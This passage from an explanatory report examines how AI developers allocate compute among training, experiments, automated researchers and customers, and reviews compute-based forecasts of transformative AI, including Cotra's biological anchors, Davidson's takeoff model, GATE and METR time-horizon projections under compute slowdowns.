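| Training runs | 40 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Synthetic data | 20 | 20 | 27 | 22 |
| Experiments | 4 | 6 | 14 | 35 |
| AI researchers | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Customers | 33 | 28 | 20 | 13 |
| Monitoring | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

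Dean's figure of 40 per cent for training in 2024 is far higher than Epoch AI's 7 per cent for final runs, mostly because the two figures define training differently. OpenAI's own accounts classify 44 per cent of its compute spending as training, 29 per cent as research and 26 per cent as inference. Dean allocates 40 per cent to training, 25 per cent to the three internal uses, and 35 per cent to customers and monitoring. Dean's training category is therefore close to OpenAI's, and only about a sixth of the spending in OpenAI's category went to final runs of released models.

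Dean's own examples also add up to less than 40 per cent. One is an initial training run that uses 100,000 H100s for four months. The other is reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns by trial and error, which uses the same number for two and a half months. Together they use 650,000 chip-months, or 22 per cent of what 250,000 H100s provide in a year.

This matters when a forecaster uses the training share to predict the size of a single run. Dean used 40 per cent and forecast a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP for 2025–26. Using 7 per cent would have given 7 × 10^26 FLOP, much closer to the size of the largest known run, Grok 4's.

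Dean puts experiments at only 4 per cent in 2024, or 10,000 H100s, and differences in definition can't explain so low a figure. About 66 per cent of OpenAI's compute spending went on R&D other than final training runs. Subtracting Dean's shares for synthetic data and AI researchers leaves 45 per cent. Even if large unreleased runs used half of that, experiments would have used more than 20 per cent, over five times Dean's figure.

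The low starting share makes growth look faster. Experiment compute at Dean's leader grows 525-fold, from 10,000 H100e in 2024 to 5.25 million in late 2027. The fleet grows 60-fold, and the share used for experiments grows almost ninefold as chips move from other uses. If experiments had already used 22 per cent of the fleet in 2024, their share would grow only 1.6-fold to reach 35 per cent, and experiment compute would grow about 95-fold.

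Dean's figures for 2026 match Anthropic's accounts well when compared in broader categories. Dean forecast 70 per cent for training and internal uses combined, and Anthropic's minimum is 66 per cent. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, also use 66 per cent as an illustrative share for capabilities research at a company under no limits. Dean forecast that alignment, the work of making AI systems follow their developers' intentions, would make up 3 per cent of internal work in 2026. Anthropic's figure is 6 per cent, but it also includes evaluations and work on understanding how models function.

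The monitoring row comes from a rule of thumb. Dean assumes that a model that takes a tenth of the compute to run checks half of what the customer-facing and research models read and write, so monitoring needs a twentieth of their compute. This gives 1.7 per cent for 2024, in line with the table, but about 1 per cent for late 2027, where the table has 4 per cent.

### From chips to AI researchers

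In early 2027, the leading company in Dean's forecast has about 7 million H100e and uses 6 per cent of them, roughly 400,000, to run AI researchers. Dean converts those 400,000 H100e into 4,000 hypothetical inference chips, each with twice the memory bandwidth of a group of H100s with the same total arithmetic speed. Each chip holds 17.8 terabytes (TB) of data and can read 720 TB a second.

The AI researchers are copies of a model with 10 trillion parameters, which fill 5 TB at 4 bits each. Dean sets aside 1.8 TB for other purposes, which leaves 11 TB for the copies' working records, the stored text that each copy has to consult as it writes. Dean calculates that 440 copies fit on a chip if their records average 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or 25 GB per copy. A standard model with the dimensions Dean assumes would need ten times as much memory for its records, so the calculation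 implies that the model compresses them, as many current models do.

To write one token for every copy, the chip reads the parameters once and each copy's record once. With 440 copies, that is 5 + 11 = 16 TB, which takes 1/45 of a second, so each copy writes 45 tokens a second.

Spreading the model over several chips makes it faster, because they can read different parts at the same time. If *n* chips share one model that serves *b* copies, the speed of each copy is:

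**tokens per second = 720*n* / (5 + 0.025*b*)**

A thousand chips run 1,000*b*/*n* copies in total. The first and last rows below are Dean's extremes, and the middle row reproduces Dean's forecast for early 2027.

| Chips per model | Copies per model | Copies on 1,000 chips | Tokens per second, each | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 440,000 | 45 | 20 million |
| 4 | 300 | 75,000 | 230 | 17 million |
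| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.4 million |

Very fast copies are wasteful because the chips reread all 5 TB of parameters to write just ten tokens. The middle arrangement is about five times as fast as the first and produces only an eighth less total output. Dean ignores communication delays between chips, which would make the faster arrangements somewhat worse.

The middle row gives 300,000 copies on 4,000 chips, and Dean estimates that each copy thinks at about 20 times human speed. By late 2027, the company has 10,000 such chips and a smaller but far more capable model with 2 trillion parameters. Dean expects it to run 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, which is 3.7 times the total output of early 2027. The extra chips account for a factor of 2.5 and the smaller model for a factor of 1.5. The forecast's summary gives higher, rounder figures of about a million copies at 500 words a second.

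These numbers depend heavily on the hypothetical chip and the short records of 20,000 tokens. Nvidia's B200 has 2.5 times the arithmetic speed of an H100 but only 2.2 times the bandwidth. With the same H100e, a company using B200s would get less than half as many copies at the same speed as it would with the hypothetical chip. An AI researcher on a long project may also need far longer records. At 200,000 tokens, a chip would fit 44 copies instead of 440, with no gain in speed.

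Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic had more than 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. That is a tenth of the number Dean expects for early 2027. The comparison is rough, because an agent waiting for a program to finish needs almost no computation, whereas Dean counts copies that are always generating text.

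### The best split

A company has divided its compute well when it would gain nothing by moving a few chips from one use to another. Suppose it has 100 units of compute for research, with 80 in the final training run and 20 in experiments. Moving 10 units to experiments shrinks the run by an eighth. The next model is still better if the extra experiments raise software efficiency by more than about 14 per cent, since 1 / 0.875 is about 1.14. If the run has only 20 units, moving 10 halves it, and the experiments would have to double efficiency to compensate.

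The example leaves out the longest-lasting benefit of experiments, which is that a better training method, unlike a larger run, improves every later model. Experiments can also prevent expensive mistakes. An Anthropic researcher interviewed in Air Street Press's *Turning compute into intelligence* describes them as a way to reduce uncertainty before the company commits compute to a big run. If a $400 million run had a one-in-four chance of failing, a test that reliably caught the problem beforehand would be worth up to $100 million.

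Some chips may be of little use for a final training run. A large run needs very fast connections between its chips, and Dean doubts that OpenAI could have linked many more than 100,000 H100s in 2024. Smaller experiments can use chips scattered across several data centres.

Dean expects experiments to become more valuable as AI takes over research, because automated researchers produce more ideas than the company can test. The forecast therefore allocates no more than 6 per cent of compute to running these researchers, since more copies would take chips away from the experiments they need. The best split depends on how far extra researchers can make up for scarce experiments, which is disputed.

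Revenue from customers is the main reason not to put all compute into research. Anthropic earned $6.84 for each dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026, and about $4.50 of that remained after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. Its filing also reports that demand exceeds the available compute, so Anthropic could probably have earned several billion dollars more by moving some research compute to customers. It still kept about two-thirds of its compute for research and internal use, which suggests that it expects an even larger return there, although additional customers might have paid less than the average one.

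A company can also buy more compute instead of reallocating what it has. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that about half of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter went on expensive short-term capacity. Figures in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) imply that the company's revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to about $1.71 in the third.

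Competition can shift compute away from research and training or towards them. A developer that wants customers this year has to release models quickly, and Epoch AI thinks market pressure is why OpenAI didn't take the time to train GPT-5 on more compute. Rivals also learn from a leader's releases and can skip some of the experiments the leader ran, which reduces the leader's reward for running them. But a company that fears losing the lead in capability may accept lower sales to speed up its research. Dean labels the late-2027 column "racing", and the leader in that scenario delays releasing its best models so it can use them internally. Even then, customers get about 2 million H100e, more than 20 times as much as in 2024, because the whole fleet has grown so much.

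The choice also depends on how soon the company expects AI to transform its own research. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so much of what it earns from customers today will pay for chips that arrive in a year or more. A company that expects slow progress has good reason to wait for those chips, but one that expects its AI to take over research within a year would do better to move the chips it already has into experiments.

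## Models that date advanced AI by the compute it would need

Forecasters often date the arrival of AI that could take over research, or all other cognitive work, by the compute needed to train it. They estimate how much effective compute the milestone requires and project how much the largest training run will use each year. The forecast date is when the projection reaches the requirement. Since nobody knows the requirement, forecasters express it as a probability distribution, often spanning many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The probability of reaching the milestone by 2035, for example, is the share of the distribution below the compute projected for 2035.

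Suppose the milestone takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as today's largest training run. If the effective compute of the largest run grows by a factor of *g* a year, it will reach that level in ln 10,000 / ln *g* years. The table gives the result for two rates of compute growth, with and without a further tripling of effective compute each year from software progress.

| Growth in training compute | Years, no software progress | Years, software improving 3× a year |
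|---|---|---|
| 4× a year | 6.6 | 3.7 |
| 2× a year | 13.3 | 5.1 |

Cutting compute growth from 4x to 2x a year doubles the time until advanced AI if all progress comes from compute, but adds only about 17 months if software keeps improving at the same rate. Software progress may also slow, because researchers need compute to find better methods.

If the milestone takes ten times as much effective compute as the forecaster thought, it arrives 11 months late if effective compute grows 12-fold each year, and 3.3 years late if it only doubles each year. Errors in the growth rate mattered more in the early forecasts, in which compute had to grow by ten or more orders of magnitude to reach the milestone.

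### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil had asked when a machine as fast as the brain would become affordable. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra asked instead how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's guide to Cotra's report, the answer combines six estimates, called biological anchors, of the compute needed with 2020 algorithms.

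| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a model as powerful as the brain, with feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | The same, but with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and slow feedback | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
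| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that all six are far too low.

Cotra gives most of the weight to the three neural network anchors. They start from a model that does as much computation per second of experience as the brain, then use trends in machine learning to estimate how many training examples it would need. The length of each example depends on the horizon, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This takes seconds if the model is writing a sentence, but may take a year if it is writing a business plan. Each thousandfold increase in the horizon raises the median compute requirement about 300-fold, and Cotra considered the right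 horizon the largest uncertainty in the report.

The two extreme anchors are cruder. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time, with the average ancestor having the computing power of a nematode worm. Cotra's first estimate for the lifetime anchor was about 10^27 FLOP. Cotra thought this was far too low, because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency and because it implied that some systems of the time already had a substantial chance of being transformative.

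To project how much compute a developer could afford, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. Algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, until it reached 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP.

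Under these assumptions, effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year after 2025 (1.32 for prices × 1.41 for spending × 1.32 for algorithms). At that rate, each order of magnitude takes 2.6 years. Once spending reaches its ceiling, it can grow only as fast as the economy. With economic growth of 3 per cent a year, effective compute grows by a factor of only 1.8 a year, and each order of magnitude takes 3.9 years. The ceiling therefore delays the milestone most if the compute requirement is high.

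The resulting forecast gave transformative AI an 8 per cent chance of arriving before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. The calculated median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision.

Cotra set every growth rate as an input to the model, so AI systems that fall short of the milestone bring in no extra investment and do none of the research, however useful they become. To include faster growth, a forecaster has to change the inputs.

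### Epoch AI's direct approach

In 2023 Epoch AI kept Cotra's method but replaced the brain with text. Its "direct approach" starts from a scaling law, a formula fitted to language models of different sizes:

**L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28**

Here *L* measures how badly a model predicts the next token, *N* is its number of parameters and *D* is the amount of training data. *E* is the error that no model can avoid, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The rest of the error distinguishes a model's writing from a person's. It shrinks as the model and its training data grow, so a judge needs to read more text to tell the two apart.

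Epoch AI counts AI as transformative once its scientific writing passes for an expert's over a long enough text. It put that length at 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, compared with about 5,600 for a typical paper. Its formula assumes an ideal judge, and Epoch AI guessed that people need about 53 times as much text to tell the AI from the expert. If a person needs 21,000 tokens, near the middle of the range, an ideal judge needs only about 400. The requirement for the AI is therefore lower if human judges are less perceptive.

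Imitating experts this closely may be an inefficient way to automate their work, so Epoch AI treats the result as an upper bound. It cuts the number of orders of magnitude between 10^25 FLOP and the estimate by two-sevenths, so a requirement of 10^32 FLOP becomes 10^30.

Like Cotra, Epoch AI extrapolated spending, chip performance and algorithmic progress from past trends, with ceilings on spending and software gains. None of these inputs responded to AI progress. The median date for transformative AI was 2029. The forecast left a 10 per cent chance that it would arrive after 2084, if at all, because a high compute requirement and low ceilings can put it out of reach for decades.

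Epoch AI's equations are more precise than its inputs. The figure of 53 came from an internal poll, and Epoch AI called it perhaps the most subjective number in the model. It is also easier to write a paper that looks right than to make the discovery it describes, although a judge who reads closely enough should notice the difference.

### The full takeoff model

Tom Davidson's full takeoff model, published in 2023 by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, drops the assumption that AI affects its own progress only after it reaches the milestone. Davidson estimated when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that companies could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised doing so, and that there would be enough compute to run AI in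 place of everyone doing those tasks.

Davidson's best guess was that AI able to perform all cognitive tasks would take 10^36 FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms, while AI able to perform 20 per cent of them would take 10^32. The gap of four orders of magnitude is a compromise between conflicting evidence:

- Larger brains go with somewhat higher intelligence in humans. By extrapolating this relationship, Davidson got a gap of only about two orders of magnitude.
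- GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as its predecessor, GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which makes it about five.
- If the easier tasks need only short-horizon training and the hardest need long-horizon training, the gap is more than five.
- Companies find it hard to automate part of a job without redesigning the rest. AI that can readily do 20 per cent of the work may therefore already be close to doing all of it, which makes the gap smaller.

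Davidson considered anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

At each step, the model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and, from that, the share of tasks AI can do. If AI takes over a share *x* of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and output rises by a factor of at least 1 / (1 − *x*). Output rises further because AI can do far more of the automated work than people did, but the remaining human tasks limit the gain. Under Davidson's best guess for the strength of this limit, the maximum factor is 1 / (1 − *x*)^3. Automating a fifth of all tasks multiplies output by 1.25 to 1.95, and automating half multiplies it by 2 to 8.

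The same formula applies to research. Davidson estimated from past data that each doubling of cumulative research spending produces about five doublings of hardware price-performance, but only 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. In this model, automation also makes the economy larger, which leaves more money for training runs. Software, chip performance and the money for compute therefore all respond to AI progress.

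Davidson still set several important assumptions outside the model, including the compute requirement, the gap, the returns to research, the ceilings on spending and the growth rate of investment. Investment growth jumps when AI can automate about 6 per cent of tasks, a point he called "wake-up", because governments and companies then recognise what AI is worth. After that, the world's spending on AI chips doubles about every three years, and developers use a rapidly growing share of those chips for the largest training run.

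Without help from AI, effective compute grows about fivefold a year while the share of chips used for the largest run is rising, and about 2.5-fold once that share reaches its ceiling. By this simple calculation, crossing the gap takes 8 years. A fuller simulation of human investment that includes more of its delays raises that to 12 years, and adding automation cuts it to 5. Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with varied inputs. The median takeoff from 20 to 100 per cent was 2.9 years, with an 80 per cent range of 0.8 to 12.5 years.

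The simulations are faster than the best-guess run partly because a low compute requirement rules out a wide gap between AI doing 20 per cent of tasks and doing 100 per cent. If AI can do very few tasks today and needs only four more orders of magnitude of compute to do them all, that gap must be less than four orders of magnitude. The median gap in the simulations was 3.3. In some runs, AI research was also easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI was already speeding up its own development when takeoff began.

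Davidson's comparison of his best-guess dates with Cotra's shows how feedback changes the effect of a high requirement.

| Requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Gap (orders of magnitude) | Cotra's model | Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 3 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 | 4 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 | 6 | 2062 | 2050 |

A requirement a million times higher delays the date by 19 years in Cotra's model but by only 12 in Davidson's. This is partly because, in Davidson's model, the gap between the compute needed for 20 per cent automation and for full automation also widens. For a given requirement, a wider gap means that AI reaches 20 per cent automation with less compute and starts helping sooner. In this model, takeoff then lasts longer but full automation comes earlier.

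The compute requirement was the most influential input. When Davidson reran the simulations with a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2033, and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7. With a lower requirement, takeoff can start while developers still use a small share of the world's chips for their largest training run, so they can cross much of the gap just by raising that share.

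### Growth overtakes the forecasts

Effective compute grew much faster than either Cotra or Davidson expected. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, puts the growth they assumed at 3.6 times a year and the measured growth at 10.7 times. The 3.6 is higher than the 2.5 calculated above, presumably because Cotra expected spending to rise fastest before 2025.

Most of the error was in software. Cotra and Davidson assumed that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the measured rate was 3 times. That difference accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall, counted in doublings. The rest is a factor of about 1.3 a year in physical compute. Longer training runs, which Cotra and Davidson had left out, are enough to explain it.

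Cotra took the software estimate mainly from one study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year. Cotra lowered this rate because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for transformative AI. According to the 2026 review, the study was misleading because image classification was an easy problem with few large gains left. Cotra had warned that the software estimate had received less attention than any other part of the model.

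With Cotra's compute requirement held fixed, the error changes the projected date by about 17 years. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and Cotra's medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10^34 FLOP, which is 11 orders of magnitude more. If compute grows 2.5 times a year, it reaches the anchor in 28 years, in 2048. If it grows 10.7 times a year, it gets there in less than 11 years, in 2031.

Cotra had already moved the median to 2040 by 2022. According to the 2026 review, John Crox recalculated Davidson's model in 2025 with Epoch AI's growth rates and got 2030. The faster growth alone moved full automation from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the compute requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, judging that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks. That judgement is much harder to check than a growth rate. *AI Futures Timelines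 and Takeoff Model* gives a range from the late 2020s to the early 2030s for updated versions of Davidson's model.

Cotra had also treated the model's growth rates as nearly certain, using single numbers for the price trend and the rate of algorithmic progress but a very wide distribution for the compute requirement. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued at the time that this made the forecast overconfident. If Cotra had used a distribution for software progress that included a rate of 3 times a year, the forecast chance of transformative AI before 2030 would have been well above 8 per cent.

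### GATE

Cotra and Davidson each had to guess how much people would spend on AI. Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) calculates the spending instead. In the model, a planner runs the world economy to maximise the value of everyone's consumption over many decades, discounting future consumption by 5 per cent a year. Each year the planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI hardware, hardware research and software research, and divides the available compute between training AI and running it.

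More training compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and more compute for running AI adds digital workers to those tasks. Both raise output, which gives the planner more to invest. Compute investment, chip performance, software efficiency and the split of compute between training and running AI therefore all respond to AI progress. The requirement for full automation, the returns to research and the physical limits are set outside the model.

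GATE's default requirement is 10^36.5 FLOP, taken from Cotra. The largest training run at the start of 2025 is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly 11 orders of magnitude less. Software efficiency can rise by at most a factor of 10,000, which closes up to four of those orders of magnitude. A model can also make up for less training by using more compute per task. By default it can use up to 100,000 times as much, and each hundredfold increase is equivalent to a tenfold larger training run, so this closes up to 2.5 more. Physical training compute has to cover the remaining 4.3 by growing at least 20,000-fold, to about 10^30 FLOP.

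GATE's default gap of 11 orders of magnitude is probably too wide. Cotra's requirement is for 2020 algorithms, but GATE sets software efficiency to 1 at the start of 2025, which omits the progress in between. Five years of threefold annual improvement would have narrowed the gap by 2.4 orders of magnitude.

The planner cannot simply buy all the compute at once, because hardware gets more expensive the faster the stock grows. If purchases in a year equal a fraction *r* of the existing stock, GATE's default settings multiply their cost by:

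**((1 + 2*r*)^4 − 1) / 8*r***

Buying half of the existing stock in a year costs 3.75 times the normal price, buying as much as the whole stock costs 10 times, and buying twice the stock costs 39 times. In 2025, customers bought about twice the world's existing stock, tripling it, yet prices rose far less than 39-fold. The default therefore looks too strict for the recent past, though it might suit a time when chip makers have no spare capacity left to convert to AI. Someone who expects a smoother supply can lower the exponent from 4 to 3, which reduces the cost of doubling the stock from 10 times the normal price to 4.3 times.

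Epoch AI reports that even with these costs, the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest announced, was to cost $500 billion. The model's planner invests so much because the world pays workers roughly $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI produce much of that value.

Real investors behave differently from GATE's planner partly because they don't know whether full automation will work at all, whereas the planner knows in advance exactly how much compute it takes. Companies also count only their own profits, while the planner counts benefits to everyone. Optional settings make the planner uncertain about the compute requirement or lead it to undervalue research, and either change reduces or delays investment. But the model has no competing companies, so it leaves out the fear of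 falling behind a rival, which can increase spending.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that GATE reaches full automation in 2034 with its median settings. Actual spending in 2025 was a small fraction of what GATE's planner spends, so the date describes what the world could do under these assumptions if it were determined and well informed. GATE is more useful for comparing policies, such as a tax on hardware or a cap on the size of training runs, because the planner adjusts its spending in response, whereas a forecaster using a model with fixed growth rates has to guess that response.

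### Objections and replies

Using the brain as a yardstick drew criticism from the start. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the anchors span more than 20 orders of magnitude and argues that such a wide range should barely reduce anyone's uncertainty. The objection was strong in 2020. However, crossing 20 orders of magnitude takes 51 years at Cotra's growth rate and only 19 at the measured rate of 10.7-fold a year, so the choice of anchor now matters much less if growth continues at that rate.

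*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* adds that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out. A forecaster who keeps only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, gets almost the same date as Cotra's average. The review leaves open whether this reflects good design or luck. The agreement is weak support for the brain comparison, since the remaining anchor still depends on it.

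Other forecasters no longer use the brain to estimate how much compute advanced AI would need. Epoch AI tried its direct approach instead, and Crox based a lower requirement on what current systems can do. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argues that trends in benchmark scores are now better evidence of the requirement than any comparison with biology. GATE still uses Cotra's figure.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about the dangers of AI, objected to the whole calculation because he expected a new kind of AI to make it irrelevant, much as nobody in 1900 could have predicted the date of the aeroplane by extrapolating the cost of existing machines. The 2026 review replies that no such break has occurred and that progress has been smooth enough to measure. But Yudkowsky also argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably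 find a faster route before then. He was right to expect earlier dates than Cotra's, although the faster progress came from existing methods.

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restated the assumption that Moore's law would continue, since even an absurdly large compute requirement eventually becomes affordable if computation keeps getting cheaper. Rising spending and better software have mattered more than cheaper chips, however, and the updated forecasts reach the milestone before a slowdown in chip progress would matter much. Nostalgebraist's broader point holds up better, because the date did depend on one or two weakly supported numbers, and the estimate of software progress proved wrong.

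All of these models also reduce capability to a single number, effective compute. *GATE* acknowledges that this hides an important distinction, since a technique that copies an existing model's abilities into one that needs less compute raises measured software efficiency but may not extend what the best models can do. The number also leaves out data, which may be scarce for tasks that involve physical experiments. *GATE* cites research suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP, a range that includes the 10^30 FLOP of physical compute its default settings require.

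The main argument for using effective compute is that it predicts performance well. Performance has followed scaling laws over a huge range, and *GATE* argues that few other factors come close when forecasting AI progress at scale. The argument is weaker for software than for hardware, because nobody can observe software efficiency directly and forecasters have to infer it from how much compute a given level of performance takes. GPT-5, for instance, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so any gain in capability has to count as better software. Effective compute can describe almost any improvement this way in hindsight, but it gives a useful forecast only if the rate of software progress is fairly stable.

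Forecasters also disagree about what percentage of tasks is already automated. Davidson put it below 1 per cent in 2023, judging by AI's market value. GATE starts from 10 per cent in 2025, a figure that includes decades of automation by ordinary software and machines. Crox's 2.5 per cent covers only AI research. A forecaster who combines one model's starting share with another's gap can easily be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

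Davidson and GATE also assume a fixed list of tasks that AI automates in order, from easy to hard. Real economies create new tasks as old ones disappear, and AI has advanced much faster in office work than in manual work. Davidson avoids some of these problems by counting only cognitive tasks. But if AI automates 95 per cent of them and then struggles with the rest, those few could hold back both the economy and AI research for years.

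Davidson's simulations also assume that AI starts doing a task as soon as it is able to, which makes the feedback too fast if companies are slow to adopt it. Davidson expected shorter delays in AI research and chip production than elsewhere, because they face fewer regulations and no distrustful customers. To allow for the remaining delays, he expected takeoff to be generally about 30 per cent slower than in the simulations, but he also gave more weight to a sudden jump in ability. His final median for takeoff was still 3 years, with an 80 per cent range of 0.3 to 20 years.

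## What happens to measured AI ability if compute growth slows

Cotra, Davidson and GATE all use a compute requirement that nobody can observe to predict when advanced AI will arrive. A forecaster can avoid guessing this requirement by taking a measure of ability that has risen for years and working out how much of the rise came from compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) did this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* and concluded that if compute grows half as fast, ability will also grow half as fast.

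The measure of ability here is the time horizon, which the research organisation METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled contractors time themselves on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR runs the AI six times on each task, fits a curve of success rate against human time and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent.

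A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on average about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, and it usually finishes several times faster than a person. Its success rate varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

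### Deriving the result

Whitfill and colleagues first assume that the time horizon depends only on effective compute:

**time horizon = F(A × C)**

Here *C* is training compute, *A* is software efficiency, and *F* is a rule whose shape the paper leaves open at this stage. The paper then assumes that software efficiency improves at a rate set by experiment compute, *E*:

**growth rate of A = constant × E^λ / A^β**

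More experiments speed up software progress, but dividing by *A*^β builds in diminishing returns, so each further percentage gain takes more experiments than the last. The equation doesn't include researchers, so in this model a million AI researchers would add nothing without more chips for their experiments. This premise rules out a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that it is contestable and that their forecasts hold only until such an explosion begins, if one does.

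If experiment compute grows steadily, software progress speeds up when *E*^λ rises faster than *A*^β and slows down when it rises more slowly, until both rise at the same rate. Software efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as experiment compute. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for this ratio at OpenAI, so doubling software efficiency takes slightly more than twice the experiment compute. They ignore the adjustment period because its half-life is months at recent growth rates, though it would be somewhat longer after a slowdown.

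The next premise is that training and experiments each take a roughly constant share of R&D compute. Both then grow at the same rate, and the equations combine into:

**growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of R&D compute**

The factor γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 per cent and the algorithms stay the same. It could change as models get larger. In the paper's estimates, which are partly based on OpenAI's tax filings, the company's R&D compute grew at a roughly constant rate from 2018 to 2025. Its models' time horizons also grew at a roughly constant rate over that period. Under the other premises, both rates could be constant only if γ was constant, which makes *F* a power law. If γ also stays constant in future, the horizon's growth rate will be a fixed multiple of compute's growth rate.

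Growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving growth of 4 times a year means 2 times a year.

### Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues used two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to test whether γ is constant. Models within a family share nearly the same training methods but differ in size, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. Horizons for Llama were measured directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than usual, and Whitfill and colleagues estimated the other horizons from benchmark scores.

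One slope fitted to all 30 data points explained 91 per cent of the variation within the groups. The relationship flattened at the largest sizes, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, which makes the largest models inefficient. Adjusting for this raised the explained variation to 95 per cent. The slope, γ, was about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8.

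The slope can also be used to estimate software progress. Dividing the growth of the time horizon by γ gives the growth of effective compute, and any growth not due to training compute must come from software. This puts software progress at about 3.5 times a year, including improvements made after initial training, which is close to the threefold rate used above. But the 95 per cent interval runs from about 2 to 37 times a year, and the slope comes from only two families.

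The test also provides little evidence about whether software progress depends on compute for experiments. It supports a power law between training compute and ability, but many theories predict such a law, including some in which software progress continues regardless of compute.

### The 10,000-fold gap again

In the earlier example, a 10,000-fold rise in effective compute took 3.7 years, or 5.1 years if only the growth of training compute halved. In the paper's model, software growth halves as well, from a factor of 3 a year to √3, or 1.73. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, and the rise takes 7.4 years.

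Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version that gives human researchers about two-thirds of the weight in software research and assumes that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The difference is small because staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute. If AI systems did the research themselves, their number could grow much faster than the number of human staff.

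The table applies these cases to the same example, using the paper's slope to convert effective compute into time horizons.

| Case | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to grow 10,000-fold | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 12× | 3.7 | 7 months |
| Compute growth halves, software unaffected | 6× | 5.1 | 10 months |
| Compute growth halves, staff keeps growing | 3.9× | 6.7 | 13 months |
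| Compute and software growth both halve | 3.5× | 7.4 | 15 months |

At this slope, 10,000 times as much effective compute raises the time horizon about 65-fold. METR originally measured GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, so the same increase would raise it to about 150 hours, a little short of a working month.

### Delays under OpenAI's spending forecast

To model a realistic slowdown, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. On this path, compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows. After 2030, it keeps growing at its 2029–30 rate.

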